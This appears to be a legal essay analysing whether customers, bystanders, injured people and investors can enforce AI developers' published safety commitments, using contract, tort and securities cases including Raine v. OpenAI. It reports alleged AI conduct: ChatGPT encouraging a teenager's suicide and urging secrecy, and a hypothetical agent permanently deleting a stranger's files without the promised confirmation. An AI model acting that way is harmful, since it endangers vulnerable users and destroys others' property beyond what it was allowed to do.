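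In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (2009), the Ninth Circuit assumed all of this was true and still dismissed the case. It held that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect the factories but had not taken on a duty to do so, which left the workers with no promise to enforce. The court pointed to the paragraph's heading and to the fact that only suppliers faced penalties. A supplier could lose Wal-Mart's business for breaking the code, but nothing happened to Wal-Mart if it never sent an inspector.

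The workers also relied on the suppliers' promises to Wal-Mart that they would provide decent conditions. An outsider can normally enforce a promise only against whoever made it, so this argument might have supported a claim against the suppliers but not against Wal-Mart. The court also rejected the workers' negligence claims, because Wal-Mart had not undertaken to protect them.

The ruling on inspections is debatable. "Will undertake" is the usual wording of a promise, and a heading is weak evidence that no promise was meant. But the court's reading makes commercial sense, because a supplier has little reason to bargain for a promise that its customer will inspect it. The workers and Wal-Mart's shoppers wanted inspections, but neither group was a party to the contracts.

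Many safety commitments have the same weakness. If a developer writes that it "may pause deployment" or "reserves the right to commission outside testing", it has kept a power without promising to use it. Even "will" may not amount to a promise if the rest of the document leaves the decision to the developer.

### Whom the parties meant to benefit

The Ninth Circuit relied on section 302 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law. Section 302 distinguishes intended beneficiaries, who can sue, from incidental ones, who just happen to gain. An outsider is an intended beneficiary only if a right to performance is "appropriate to effectuate the intention of the parties". In addition, either keeping the promise must pay a debt that its recipient owes the outsider, or the circumstances must show that the recipient wants the outsider to benefit.

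The classic example is *Lawrence v. Fox* (1859). Holly owed Lawrence $300 and lent Fox the same amount, and Fox promised Holly that he would repay it to Lawrence. When Fox didn't pay, a New York court let Lawrence sue him.

In *Goonewardene v. ADP, LLC*, Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye (2019) set out California's version of the test in three parts. The third party must be likely to benefit from the contract. Providing that benefit must be a "motivating purpose" of the contracting parties, not just a result they knew would follow. And letting the third party sue must fit the contract's objectives and what the contracting parties could reasonably expect. They need not have thought about lawsuits when they signed.

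Sharmalee Goonewardene's claim failed this test. She sued ADP, which calculated payroll for her employer, a travel company that she said had underpaid her for years. The court held that the company had hired ADP for its own benefit, not its employees'. It added that if every underpaid worker could sue ADP, ADP would pass the legal costs on to employers through higher prices.

Two older California cases show how much the last part of the test matters. In *Lucas v. Hamm* (1961), people who lost an inheritance because a lawyer had allegedly botched a will could sue him, since his client was dead and nobody else could enforce the contract. In *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), companies had promised the federal government that they would train and hire unemployed people. The government had meant to help the trainees, but those who never got jobs could not sue for damages because the contract gave the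 government its own process for settling disputes and limited what the companies could owe.

In the running example, the stranger whose files the agent deleted would probably lose, as Goonewardene did. The customer bought the agent to get work done, and the developer sold it to make money. Unless the contract said otherwise, neither was trying to protect other people on the server.

### A published policy that two cities tried to enforce

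The National Football League's relocation policy came about in a similar way to a safety framework. In 1984 the league lost an antitrust case over its refusal to let the Raiders move to Los Angeles, and a US senator proposed an independent board that could block moves. That December the league issued its own policy, using the nine factors from the senator's bill. The California Court of Appeal suggested in *City of Oakland v. The Oakland Raiders* (2022) that the league may have done so to avoid losing control over these decisions. In 1996 the league and the U.S. Conference of Mayors drafted a joint statement that relocation decisions should take account of fans, communities and taxpayers.

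When the Raiders left for Las Vegas, Oakland sued the NFL and its 32 clubs for breaking the league's relocation policy. The city had a stronger starting point than a reader of an AI developer's framework, because a former commissioner had testified that the clubs "agreed by contract" to follow the league's procedures. According to Midpage, the court accepted that Oakland was likely to benefit from the policy and that helping cities was one of its motivating purposes. Oakland still lost, because the policy let the clubs use their business judgment and decide by a three-fourths vote, and lawsuits by cities would have been inconsistent with that freedom.

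St. Louis had much more success suing over the same policy after the Rams left for Los Angeles. The league argued that the policy was only a guideline and not a contract, but it repeatedly failed to get the case dismissed (BNN Bloomberg, 2021). Bloomberg Law's *NFL, Rams Settle Suit Over St. Louis Move for $790 Million* (2021) reports that the settlement avoided a January trial that could have exposed confidential details of the league's finances. A settlement sets no precedent, and St. Louis had also alleged fraud. But the case shows how valuable a doubtful claim can become if it survives long enough that a company risks having to disclose its secrets, which AI developers also have reason to guard.

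The Oakland ruling is the more useful guide to how a California court would treat a safety framework. Developers usually keep the final decision about whether a safeguard is adequate, much as the clubs kept their vote. A court could accept that OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework to protect the public and still conclude that OpenAI never expected the public to enforce it.

### Contracts that repeat a statute

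Courts are stricter when the contract is with a government. In *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court case, drug companies had signed standard agreements with the federal health department that capped their prices for hospitals and clinics serving the poor. Santa Clara County, which ran several of these facilities, sued nine companies, alleging that they had charged more than the cap. The agreements named such facilities as recipients of the discount, so the county looked like an intended beneficiary.

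The Court ruled against the county without dissent. Congress had set the price caps by statute and left enforcement to the department, and the agreements only repeated the statute's terms. The county's claim was therefore "in essence a suit to enforce the statute itself", which Congress had not allowed. The Court also worried that thousands of facilities might bring uncoordinated suits and win conflicting rulings. Evidence of poor enforcement did not persuade the Court, because Congress had responded by strengthening the department's powers.

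Only the attorney general can seek penalties under California's SB 53. If a state agency bought an AI system under a contract that merely required the developer to comply with SB 53, the developer would cite *Astra* against any outsider who tried to enforce that term. *Astra* concerned a federal program, so it would not bind a California court, but its reasoning would carry weight.

A contract that required the developer to follow its model specification would be different, because SB 53 does not require that. The Supreme Court noted that the county had not alleged a breach of any obligation found only in the agreements. It also left open whether a government agency can expressly authorize outsiders to sue. A public buyer that wants to give outsiders rights should therefore say so in the contract and ask for something the law doesn't already require.

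### English law lets the parties decide in words

The UK Parliament's *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* relies less on judges' views of what the parties wanted. An outsider can enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term "purports to confer a benefit on him", unless in the second case the contract shows that the parties did not intend the outsider to enforce it. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description, though that person need not exist when the parties sign.

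An outsider who qualifies can get the same remedies as a party, including damages and an injunction, but is generally subject to the contract's terms, including any that limit the developer's liability or require arbitration. Once the outsider has agreed to the term or foreseeably relied on it, the parties usually cannot cancel or change the right without the outsider's consent, unless they reserved the power to do so.

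The Act would not have helped the workers' claim about inspections if an English court had also read the clause as reserving a right to inspect. It might have helped them against the factories, whose promises about pay and hours were plainly for the workers' benefit. English commercial contracts routinely exclude the Act with a single sentence. The Act also gives outsiders no rights under a company's constitution, so an English developer could not create any simply by putting a safety commitment in its articles of association.

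### Whether a published policy is a contract at all

All these rules assume a contract. Wal-Mart's code was part of its supply contracts, but developers publish their specifications on websites. The closest cases concern online privacy policies, beginning with those of airlines.

After the September 11 attacks, NASA asked Northwest Airlines for passenger data for security research. Northwest handed over names, addresses, credit card numbers and itineraries without telling its passengers. In its *nwa.com Reservations, CyberSavers, and WorldPerks Award Travel Reservations Privacy Policy*, Northwest had told users of its booking site that they were in "complete control" of their travel planning, including how the airline used their information.

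In *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines Corporations* (2004), Chief Judge Hovland dismissed the passengers' contract claim because "broad statements of company policy do not generally give rise to contract claims", and because the passengers had neither alleged that they had read the policy nor identified any loss from the breach. A federal court in Minnesota had reached the same result that June, according to Internet Library. *Dyer* is a weaker precedent than it looks because the passengers had not defended their contract claim and were trying to drop it.

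Other courts have been more receptive. In 2005, a federal judge in New York considered a contract claim against JetBlue, which had also shared passenger data. She was willing to decide later who had read the privacy policy, but she dismissed the claim because the passengers had suffered no recoverable loss. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2021), a federal judge in California let users of the Chrome browser pursue a contract claim based partly on its privacy notice. The notice had told them they did not need to provide personal information to use Chrome, which is much more specific than a general statement about respecting privacy.

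Scholars disagree about which approach is more common. A Restatement on consumer contracts concluded from a count of decisions that most courts treat privacy policies as contract terms. Gregory Klass's *Empiricism and Privacy Policies in the Restatement of Consumer Contract Law* tried to reproduce the count and found fewer relevant decisions in the same data, with a smaller share that supported that conclusion. A reply in The ALI Adviser said that the Restatement rested on a broad review of the case law and that critics had exaggerated the role of counting.

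A company can largely settle in advance whether its published policy gives anyone enforceable rights. Delta's privacy policy said it was "not a contract" and denied giving anyone legal rights. According to FBT Gibbons' *Do We Have a Contract*, a court relied on that language when it dismissed a customer's contract claim. An AI developer could put a similar disclaimer at the top of its specification, though consumer law would still apply.

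The customer in the running example has a better claim than Northwest's passengers did. "The agent will ask before any irreversible action" is specific, and the customer lost files when the agent didn't ask. If the customer had read the sentence before buying, a court could well treat it as part of the deal. The same argument would not help the stranger, who made no deal with the developer.

### The contracts that developers actually sign

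Publication alone may not create a contract, so a claimant would do better to find the commitment in a signed agreement. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement for business customers contains a promising warranty that "the Services will conform in all material respects with the Documentation".

A customer would have to show that "Documentation" includes the Model Spec. In software contracts the word usually means user guides and technical manuals. The older wording of OpenAI's *Business Terms* was more helpful to customers because it covered "the documentation we provide to you or otherwise make publicly available". It also incorporated "any other guidelines or policies we may provide in writing", though OpenAI could have replied that this meant rules for customers. Even if the warranty covered the Spec, OpenAI could argue that a model that sometimes falls short of the Spec still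 conforms to it, because the Spec includes a warning that this may happen.

The agreement is firmer about security. OpenAI promises to "comply with the Security Measures", a separate set of commitments. OpenAI may update them, but if an update materially weakens the security of the services as a whole, the customer can end the contract within five business days. A large customer could ask for the same arrangement for the Preparedness Framework or the Model Spec. The customer would then have a claim if OpenAI broke the current version, and the right to end the contract if OpenAI weakened it.

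Other terms would limit what a customer could recover. OpenAI usually caps its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a business that paid $200 a month for a year could recover at most $2,400. OpenAI also excludes most indirect losses, such as lost profits. Neither limit applies to OpenAI's gross negligence or willful misconduct. If these terms governed the running example, the customer would use the test results the developer ignored to argue that one of these exceptions applied. But the case would go to arbitration, which is usually private, so other customers might never learn what the developer knew.

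OpenAI's *Service terms*, which it updated on November 13, 2026, override the main agreement where the two conflict. A customer who negotiates a special promise should therefore make sure that later changes to the standard terms cannot override it.

These contracts offer outsiders very little. Customers promise OpenAI that they won't use its services to violate other people's rights, and OpenAI "may" suspend those who do. This resembles the arrangement in *Doe v. Wal-Mart*, where Wal-Mart received promises of good conduct and kept the option of enforcing them. Customers must also cover OpenAI's costs if an outsider brings a claim related to an application the customer built with OpenAI's models. Software companies also commonly include a clause limiting rights under the contract to the parties.

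Consumer terms are no more promising. The supermarket chain Ralphs tried to use the arbitration clause in a customer's agreement with Instacart, the grocery delivery service. A California court held that Ralphs was not a third-party beneficiary because helping it was not a motivating purpose of the agreement. Someone who is not a party to a chatbot's terms of use has little hope of enforcing them if even a supermarket cannot enforce the terms of an app that sells its groceries.

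Governments have more bargaining power than ordinary customers and more reason to care about the public. A July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" directed federal agencies to require in their contracts that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors could meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as their models' specifications. Under such a contract, an agency can end the agreement over a model's behavior and charge the vendor for removing the model. Members of the public gain no enforceable rights, because the order includes the standard clause denying them.

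Developers also sign agreements with outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities. Such an agreement could require the developer to provide a model before release, and the evaluator could enforce that promise as a party, without proving it was a beneficiary. But an evaluator that sued would risk losing access to future models. It might make sense to let someone less dependent on the developer enforce the promise.

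### A clause that would give outsiders rights

No developer is known to have given outsiders a right to enforce its specification, but a contract could do it in a few sentences. This clause, written for the running example, would go in the developer's agreement with each customer:

> (1) The Developer promises the Customer and every Affected Person that the Agent will get the Customer's confirmation before it permanently deletes anyone's data. (2) An "Affected Person" is anyone, other than the Customer, whose data the Agent permanently deletes while working for the Customer. (3) The parties make this promise to protect Affected Persons, and each Affected Person may enforce it against the Developer in court. (4) If the Developer breaks the promise, it will pay each Affected Person's reasonable costs of restoring or replacing the data, up to $50,000. The Customer need not reimburse the Developer.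 (5) The Developer may change this clause only for deletions that happen at least 30 days after it publishes the change. (6) This clause overrides any other term between the Developer and the Customer.

The word "promises" places a duty on the company, and the duty to pay in paragraph 4 creates a consequence for ignoring it. The Ninth Circuit found both missing from Wal-Mart's contracts. Paragraph 2 identifies the class by description, as the English Act requires, so nobody has to know a third party's name in advance.

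The phrase "in order to protect Affected Persons" is meant to satisfy California's motivating-purpose test. After the Oakland ruling, Cal Corporate Law's *Should Contracts Abjure Any Unstated Motivating Purposes* (2022) raised the possibility that companies might instead disclaim any purpose their contract doesn't mention. The phrase "may enforce it" satisfies the English Act directly, and in California it would make it very hard for the developer to say that it never expected outsiders to sue. The phrase "in court" keeps these claims out of arbitration.

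Paragraph 5 matters because a stranger usually won't know that the clause exists. The English Act restricts changes only after the outsider has agreed to the term or relied on it, and a stranger will have done neither. California's Civil Code lets an outsider enforce a contract only until the parties rescind it. Without paragraph 5, a developer might try to cancel the promise as soon as it heard about a deletion. Paragraph 6 prevents standard terms, such as a liability cap, from removing or limiting the rights the clause gives.

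With this clause, the stranger could recover the cost of the files without having read the specification and without proving that the developer was careless. The developer's rewrite of its public statement ten days later would not affect the claim. Other users, who faced the same 8% risk but lost nothing, would have no claim.

A safety framework would need a different clause, because it is mainly meant to prevent disasters, and compensation afterwards would come too late. A government buyer could require the developer to apply the safeguards in a named version of its framework, and could let a particular watchdog group ask a court to order compliance. English law allows the parties to name an outsider and give it the remedies a party would have. The group would have suffered no loss, so it could expect an order but no significant damages. In an American federal court, the lack of concrete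 injury would probably end the case, so the contract should send disputes to a state court that would hear them.

### Why a developer would refuse

A developer's lawyers would object first to the cost. The developer knows roughly how many customers it has, but not how many strangers have data on those customers' servers. If one bad release deleted the files of 20,000 strangers, the clause would expose the developer to as much as $1 billion in liability. A cap on total liability per incident would make the risk easier to insure, but would leave some victims with less compensation.

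They would also say that the developer cannot guarantee how a model behaves. Paragraph 1 makes the developer liable for a single failure even if it tested the agent carefully. The developer could instead make a promise about its own conduct, such as not releasing a version that fails to ask in more than 1% of agreed tests. The developer in the running example would have broken that promise by releasing an agent that failed in 8% of cases. But under such a promise, a stranger who lost files to a version that passed the tests would get nothing.

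Responsibility is also hard to assign, because the customer decides which systems the agent can reach. A customer who gives it access to a shared server without keeping backups may deserve part of the blame. The clause could exclude cases where the customer turned off a safeguard, although the stranger had no control over that either.

The developer might also fear being the only company to offer such a right. It would pay claims that its competitors avoid and, as in *Goonewardene*, would probably pass the cost on to customers. That is a fair objection to giving rights to everyone who reads a specification, but a weaker one to compensating people whose files the product has destroyed. Somebody has to bear that loss, and the developer is better placed than a stranger to prevent it.

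Customers have some reason to insist on the clause, even though it protects other people. A stranger who loses files will often sue the business that was running the agent, and that business would rather have the developer pay. Small customers have to accept standard terms, so a large company or a government that can threaten to buy elsewhere would most likely be the first to obtain such a clause.

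## Injured people: Raine v. OpenAI

A person harmed by an AI model can sue its developer without a contract under tort law, which compensates people for wrongful injuries. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. Their 16-year-old son had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They rely heavily on the Model Spec, but they mostly argue that it was a cause of his death, not that OpenAI broke a promise in it.

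### How the parents use the Model Spec

The *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed for the family that autumn, alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon confiding in it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide. Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT validated those thoughts, gave him information about methods, urged him to keep his plans from his family and offered to draft a farewell note. They say OpenAI's automated system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

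The Raines compare three versions of OpenAI's rules. In guidelines from July 2022, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests for inappropriate content, including self-harm, with an answer such as "I can't answer that." OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o. In it, OpenAI told ChatGPT to give distressed users a space to feel heard, direct them to support, and not "change or quit the conversation". In the February 2025 version, published two months before Adam died, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on taking care in risky situations.

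The parents argue that these changes made ChatGPT defective and that a careful company would have kept the refusal. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest, because the 2022 guidelines defined self-harm content as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it, which does not necessarily cover a teenager saying that he feels suicidal. OpenAI could also argue that a flat refusal may make someone in crisis feel rejected. But in September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal users by immediately saying it is not human and sending them to people who can help, which is hard to reconcile with an instruction never to quit the conversation.

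The February 2025 Spec also said that ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm". If the conversations went as the Raines describe, the model broke this rule repeatedly. That supports a second argument, that OpenAI sold a product it knew did not reliably follow the company's own safety rule. This argument is closer to a claim that OpenAI broke a commitment, but it is in some tension with the first, in which ChatGPT did what OpenAI told it to do. The Raines answer that OpenAI gave the model contradictory instructions.

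The second argument depends on what OpenAI knew before April 2025. On the day the Raines sued, the company wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The Raines also cite test results that OpenAI published that month, which they read as showing that GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% in longer exchanges. OpenAI published both after Adam's death, so the family needs internal records to show that the company had seen the problem earlier.

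### OpenAI's answer and the joined cases

OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. It claimed that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it (Insurance Journal, 2025). He had also told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI added that Adam had broken its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's consent and banned using ChatGPT for self-harm.

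The referrals are good evidence that OpenAI took some precautions, but they don't rebut the claim that ChatGPT also encouraged him. A model can recommend a crisis line and later say something harmful, and OpenAI has described its safeguards failing in roughly that way. His earlier suicidal thoughts don't defeat the case by themselves, because California law requires the defendant's conduct to be a substantial factor in the harm, not the only cause.

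In February 2026 a judge joined the Raines' case with 11 others over the family's objection and paused them all until a trial judge took over (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Four more suits followed in October, and the group behind them expects them to join the rest (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

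As of early December 2026, the court appears not to have set a trial date or ruled on the Raines' claims, so no court has decided what the Model Spec proves in their case.

### A published rule as evidence of reasonable care

In a negligence case, a developer's published rule can help show how much care was reasonable, because the developer evidently thought the precaution was useful and possible. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which involved a collision with a police car on its way to an emergency, the California Supreme Court held that a jury could consider the police department's own rules on emergency driving.

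A company that breaks its own rule is not automatically negligent. New York's highest court held in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005) that if a company's internal rule requires more than reasonable care, breaking it is not even evidence of negligence. An AI developer would probably argue that the more ambitious parts of its specification require more than reasonable care.

Following one's own rule is not a complete defense either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be careless. The Raines need this principle for their first argument, that OpenAI was wrong to adopt the rules it did.

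In the running example, the developer's sentence and its test results are much stronger evidence together than apart. The sentence shows that the developer thought asking first was the right precaution, and the tests show that the developer knew the agent skipped it 8% of the time. The developer might be able to keep its later rewrite of the sentence out of evidence, because California generally bars plaintiffs from using precautions taken after an accident to prove negligence. But the original sentence would still be admissible.

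### Taking on the job of protecting someone

American law usually imposes no duty to protect other people from dangers one did not create, but someone who takes on that job must do it carefully. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after the lamp in a Coast Guard lighthouse went out. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government did not have to run a lighthouse, but once it did so and sailors relied on the light, it had to keep the lamp working or warn them.

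The Second Restatement of Torts, another of the American Law Institute's summaries, calls this an undertaking. Section 323 covers services that protect the person who receives them. Section 324A covers services to one person that the provider should recognize as necessary to protect somebody else. If the provider is careless, that other person can recover for physical harm when at least one of these is true:

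1. The carelessness increased the risk of harm.

2. The provider had taken over a duty that the recipient of the services owed to the injured person.

3. The harm happened because either the recipient or the injured person relied on the undertaking.

The third condition matters for people who never read a developer's documents, because a customer's reliance can be enough.

It is less clear that publishing a commitment counts as an undertaking. The Restatement leaves open whether a promise is enough if the person who made it never starts to carry it out. On a strict view, a developer that monitored its models badly could be liable, while one that promised to monitor them and never did would not be, which seems backwards. The Ninth Circuit took a fairly strict view of Wal-Mart's inspections when it rejected the factory workers' negligence claims.

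The doctrine could still help the Raines. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who counseled a suicidal man had no duty to refer him to professionals. If OpenAI cited that case, the Raines could reply that OpenAI had publicly adopted a policy of directing people to crisis resources and had trained ChatGPT to do so. They could also reply that ChatGPT actively made things worse, whereas the pastors were accused only of doing too little. The second reply is probably better, and it doesn't depend on an undertaking.

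### Vedanta and public claims of supervision

English law comes closer to treating publication itself as an undertaking. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), 1,826 Zambian villagers sued the British mining company Vedanta and its Zambian subsidiary, alleging that waste from a copper mine had polluted their water and farmland. A parent company is not normally responsible for its subsidiary's negligence, but Vedanta had said in a published report that its own board oversaw its subsidiaries.

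Lord Briggs, writing for the UK Supreme Court, reasoned that a parent company may owe a duty to outsiders if it publicly claims to supervise and control its subsidiaries, even if it does not actually do so. Its failure to act might then be "the abdication of a responsibility which it has publicly undertaken". He did not suggest that the villagers needed to have read the report.

The court decided only that the villagers had an arguable case and could pursue it in England. The villagers also had evidence that Vedanta was involved in running the mine, so they did not rely on its publications alone. The companies settled in 2021 without admitting liability, before a trial could decide the point.

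This reasoning could apply to AI companies with several corporate layers. The Raines have sued OpenAI's nonprofit as well as its business, partly because they say the nonprofit is responsible for publishing the Model Spec. In England, a claimant could argue that a parent company that publicly claims to oversee its subsidiary's safety work must do so carefully. It would be harder to hold a developer responsible for its customers this way, because it controls them much less than a parent controls a subsidiary.

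### Promises that someone relied on

Promissory estoppel lets a court enforce a promise without a contract. The person who made the promise must have had reason to expect someone to rely on it, someone must have relied on it, and leaving it unenforced must be unjust.

The leading internet case is *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), which the Ninth Circuit summarized in *The Estate of Carson Bride v. Yolo Technologies, Inc* (Siler, 2024). Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted nude images of her in a fake profile on Yahoo's website. Yahoo's director of communications promised her by phone to have the profile removed, but nothing happened. In its defense, Yahoo cited Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects websites from being treated as the publisher of content other people post.

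The Ninth Circuit rejected Barnes's claim that Yahoo had been careless in carrying out an undertaking, because removing a profile is something publishers do. It let her pursue promissory estoppel because that claim rested on Yahoo's promise, not on its role as a publisher. The court also said that a "general monitoring policy" would not make a company liable, and that a company could protect itself by disclaiming any intent to be bound. A model specification is much more like a general policy than a personal promise by phone.

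In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo* (2024), the same court was more generous to people who rely on a published statement. YOLO ran an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers. It told new users that it would ban people who behaved inappropriately and reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages. Three children and the family of a fourth, Carson Bride, who had died by suicide, alleged that YOLO, which had at most ten employees for ten million users, never did this.

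Siler held that Section 230 did not block the families' misrepresentation claims, because they wanted to hold YOLO to its own promise. He wrote that the law does not immunize internet companies "from breaking their promises". But he held that it did block their claims that anonymity made the app defective, since the harm came from other users' messages. The law professor Eric Goldman objected in *When It Comes to Section 230, the Ninth Circuit is a Chaos Agent* that plaintiffs could now avoid Section 230 by suing over almost anything a website says about itself.

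In May 2026 the trial judge dismissed the families' case, even though YOLO had stopped defending itself (Goldman, 2026, *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up Section 230*). The judge found terms such as "harassing messages" and "inappropriate usage" too vague to enforce. The judge also concluded that YOLO had been threatening bullies, not promising anything to their victims, and that the families had not plausibly shown that they were justified in relying on its words.

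The sentence in the running example, "The agent will ask before any irreversible action," would support a stronger claim. It is addressed to the people who buy the agent, and permanently deleting files is clearly irreversible. A customer who gave the agent access to important files because of that sentence would have a good claim. Much of the real Model Spec is closer to YOLO's warnings, because it relies on judgment.

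Section 230 also protects AI developers less than it protects YOLO. The law covers publishing content that somebody else provides, but ChatGPT composes its own answers, and an agent that deletes files is not publishing anything.

### Whether the stranger can sue

The stranger whose files the agent deleted cannot use promissory estoppel, because he or she did not know about the specification and so could not have relied on it. Negligence is more promising, because the stranger could discover the specification after the deletion and still use it as evidence of what reasonable care required, without having relied on it. He or she would have to show that the developer owed a duty to other people on the same server. Such a duty seems fair when the developer sells an agent that can delete their files.

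Section 324A might also help the stranger if the customer relied on the sentence, for example by not adding a separate confirmation step. The stranger would then need evidence from the customer, who may be a defendant in the same lawsuit and would have an incentive to blame the developer.

In either case the stranger must prove that the files would have been saved if the agent had asked first. If the customer approved every request without reading it, asking would have made no difference.

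The type of loss is a more serious obstacle. Sections 323 and 324A cover only physical harm, meaning injury to people, land or belongings. California negligence law also generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that suffered no property damage but lost customers when a gas leak drove residents away. The stranger would argue that the files were property and the agent destroyed them. Courts have disagreed, often in insurance disputes, about whether data counts as physical property.

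Strict product liability, which the Raines also rely on, makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The California Supreme Court extended it to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). Under one test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and a published specification could help show what consumers expect. But the stranger would have to persuade a court that an AI agent is a product, and would face the same argument about data.

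The European Union has settled both questions for consumers. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers the destruction of data that people do not use professionally. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, if the agent was defective, the stranger could recover for lost family photographs but not for lost business records.

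People who never used ChatGPT are already suing OpenAI over physical harm, and their claims avoid the problem of data. One of the 12 cases that the San Francisco court joined concerns a woman whose son killed her and then himself. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a related suit over the same deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge ruled on the overlap between the two courts, not on whether OpenAI owed the woman a duty.

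### Compensation after the fact

Tort law gives no remedy to the other users in the running example, because they lost nothing. It is also a poor way to enforce safety frameworks, because a developer that skips a safety test owes no compensation if nobody is hurt. If a disaster does happen, the company may be unable to pay, as YOLO's disappearance from its own case suggests.

Successful plaintiffs usually receive only money, but the Raines have also asked for an order that would make ChatGPT end conversations about self-harm and require age verification and parental controls. The request accompanies a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which they added because Adam paid for a ChatGPT subscription. The order would replace parts of the Model Spec with rules that the Raines consider safer, rather than enforce it, and a judge would have to decide whether those rules are safer.

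Courts can sometimes act before further harm occurs. In April 2026 a woman obtained a temporary order requiring OpenAI to keep her former boyfriend's ChatGPT account suspended (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). She said she was in immediate danger from him, and he had allegedly used the chatbot to harass her. She did not need to be OpenAI's customer, but she could point to an identifiable person and a specific threat.

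The threat of damages can still change a developer's behavior. OpenAI announced parental controls within weeks of the Raines' suit, though the family calls them superficial. Injured people also have strong reasons to pursue a case when officials lose interest. But many injury cases end in confidential settlements. If the Raines' case does, the public may never learn whether OpenAI knew that ChatGPT was breaking the company's rule on self-harm.

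## Investors: the Hewlett-Packard code of ethics case

Investors can sue when bad news lowers a company's share price, even if they have never used its products, but only over certain kinds of statements. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard (HP), whose chief executive had broken the company's published code of ethics. The ruling protects much of what AI developers publish about safety, but not specific claims about what a company already does. Shareholders of a public benefit corporation (PBC), such as Anthropic or OpenAI's business, have a separate right to sue over its public purpose.

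### What HP's shareholders had to prove

In 2006 the public learned that investigators working for HP had impersonated directors and journalists to get their phone records. Mark Hurd, the chief executive, became chairman and promised to restore the company's ethics. HP later revised its code, the Standards of Business Conduct. In August 2010 Hurd resigned after HP found that he had broken the code by filing inaccurate expense reports that hid a personal relationship with a contractor. HP's shares fell 8% on the next trading day.

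A union retirement fund led the suit, arguing that HP and Hurd had committed fraud by promoting high ethical standards while Hurd was secretly violating them (Daniels, 2017, *9th Circ. Won't Revive HP Investors' Suit Over CEO Ethics*).

Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule on securities fraud, only investors who bought or sold shares can sue, not those who simply kept them. The investor must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement, that the statement was material, and that the investor lost money when the truth came out. A statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In a widely traded company, the investor usually doesn't need to have read the statement, because courts presume that the share price reflected it. This gives investors a large advantage over customers, who often have to prove that they relied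 on a developer's words.

Puffery fails this test because nobody can prove a vague boast false, and no sensible investor would pay more for a share on the basis of one.

The Ninth Circuit held that corporate ethics codes are "inherently aspirational", as the law firm Simpson Thacher (2017) reported. HP's code set out how employees should behave, and did not state that they all did. The court also rejected the shareholders' argument that HP should have disclosed Hurd's conduct, because HP "did not reasonably suggest that there would be no violations", according to the law firm Benesch.

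The judges worried that a ruling for the shareholders could turn every breach of an ethics code into securities fraud. Federal rules require listed companies to publish a code for their senior executives or explain why they have none, so almost every listed company would have been at risk. An AI developer could make the same argument about the safety framework that SB 53 requires, but the argument would be weaker because the law also requires the developer to follow its framework, which gives investors more reason to assume that it does.

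### The wording in Signet and Cigna

Signet Jewelers, which owns the Kay and Jared chains, also published a code of conduct. Its shareholders alleged that executives had pressed female employees for sex and tied promotions to it. According to Midpage, the shareholders cited the code's assurances that Signet promoted people on merit and disciplined misconduct.

In 2018 Judge Colleen McMahon, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, let the case against Signet proceed. She reasoned that investors can sue over statements in a code that are "directly at odds with the conduct alleged", as The D&O Diary (2018) reported. She dismissed as puffery Signet's more general statements about how much it valued its employees.

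HP had urged its staff to act ethically, whereas Signet had described how it made decisions, which a court could check against its personnel records. The scale of the misconduct also mattered. One executive's false expense reports do not disprove a general statement about a company, while a widespread practice of trading promotions for sex would disprove a claim to promote on merit. Investors had further reason to care about Signet's assurances because it was defending a large discrimination case at the time.

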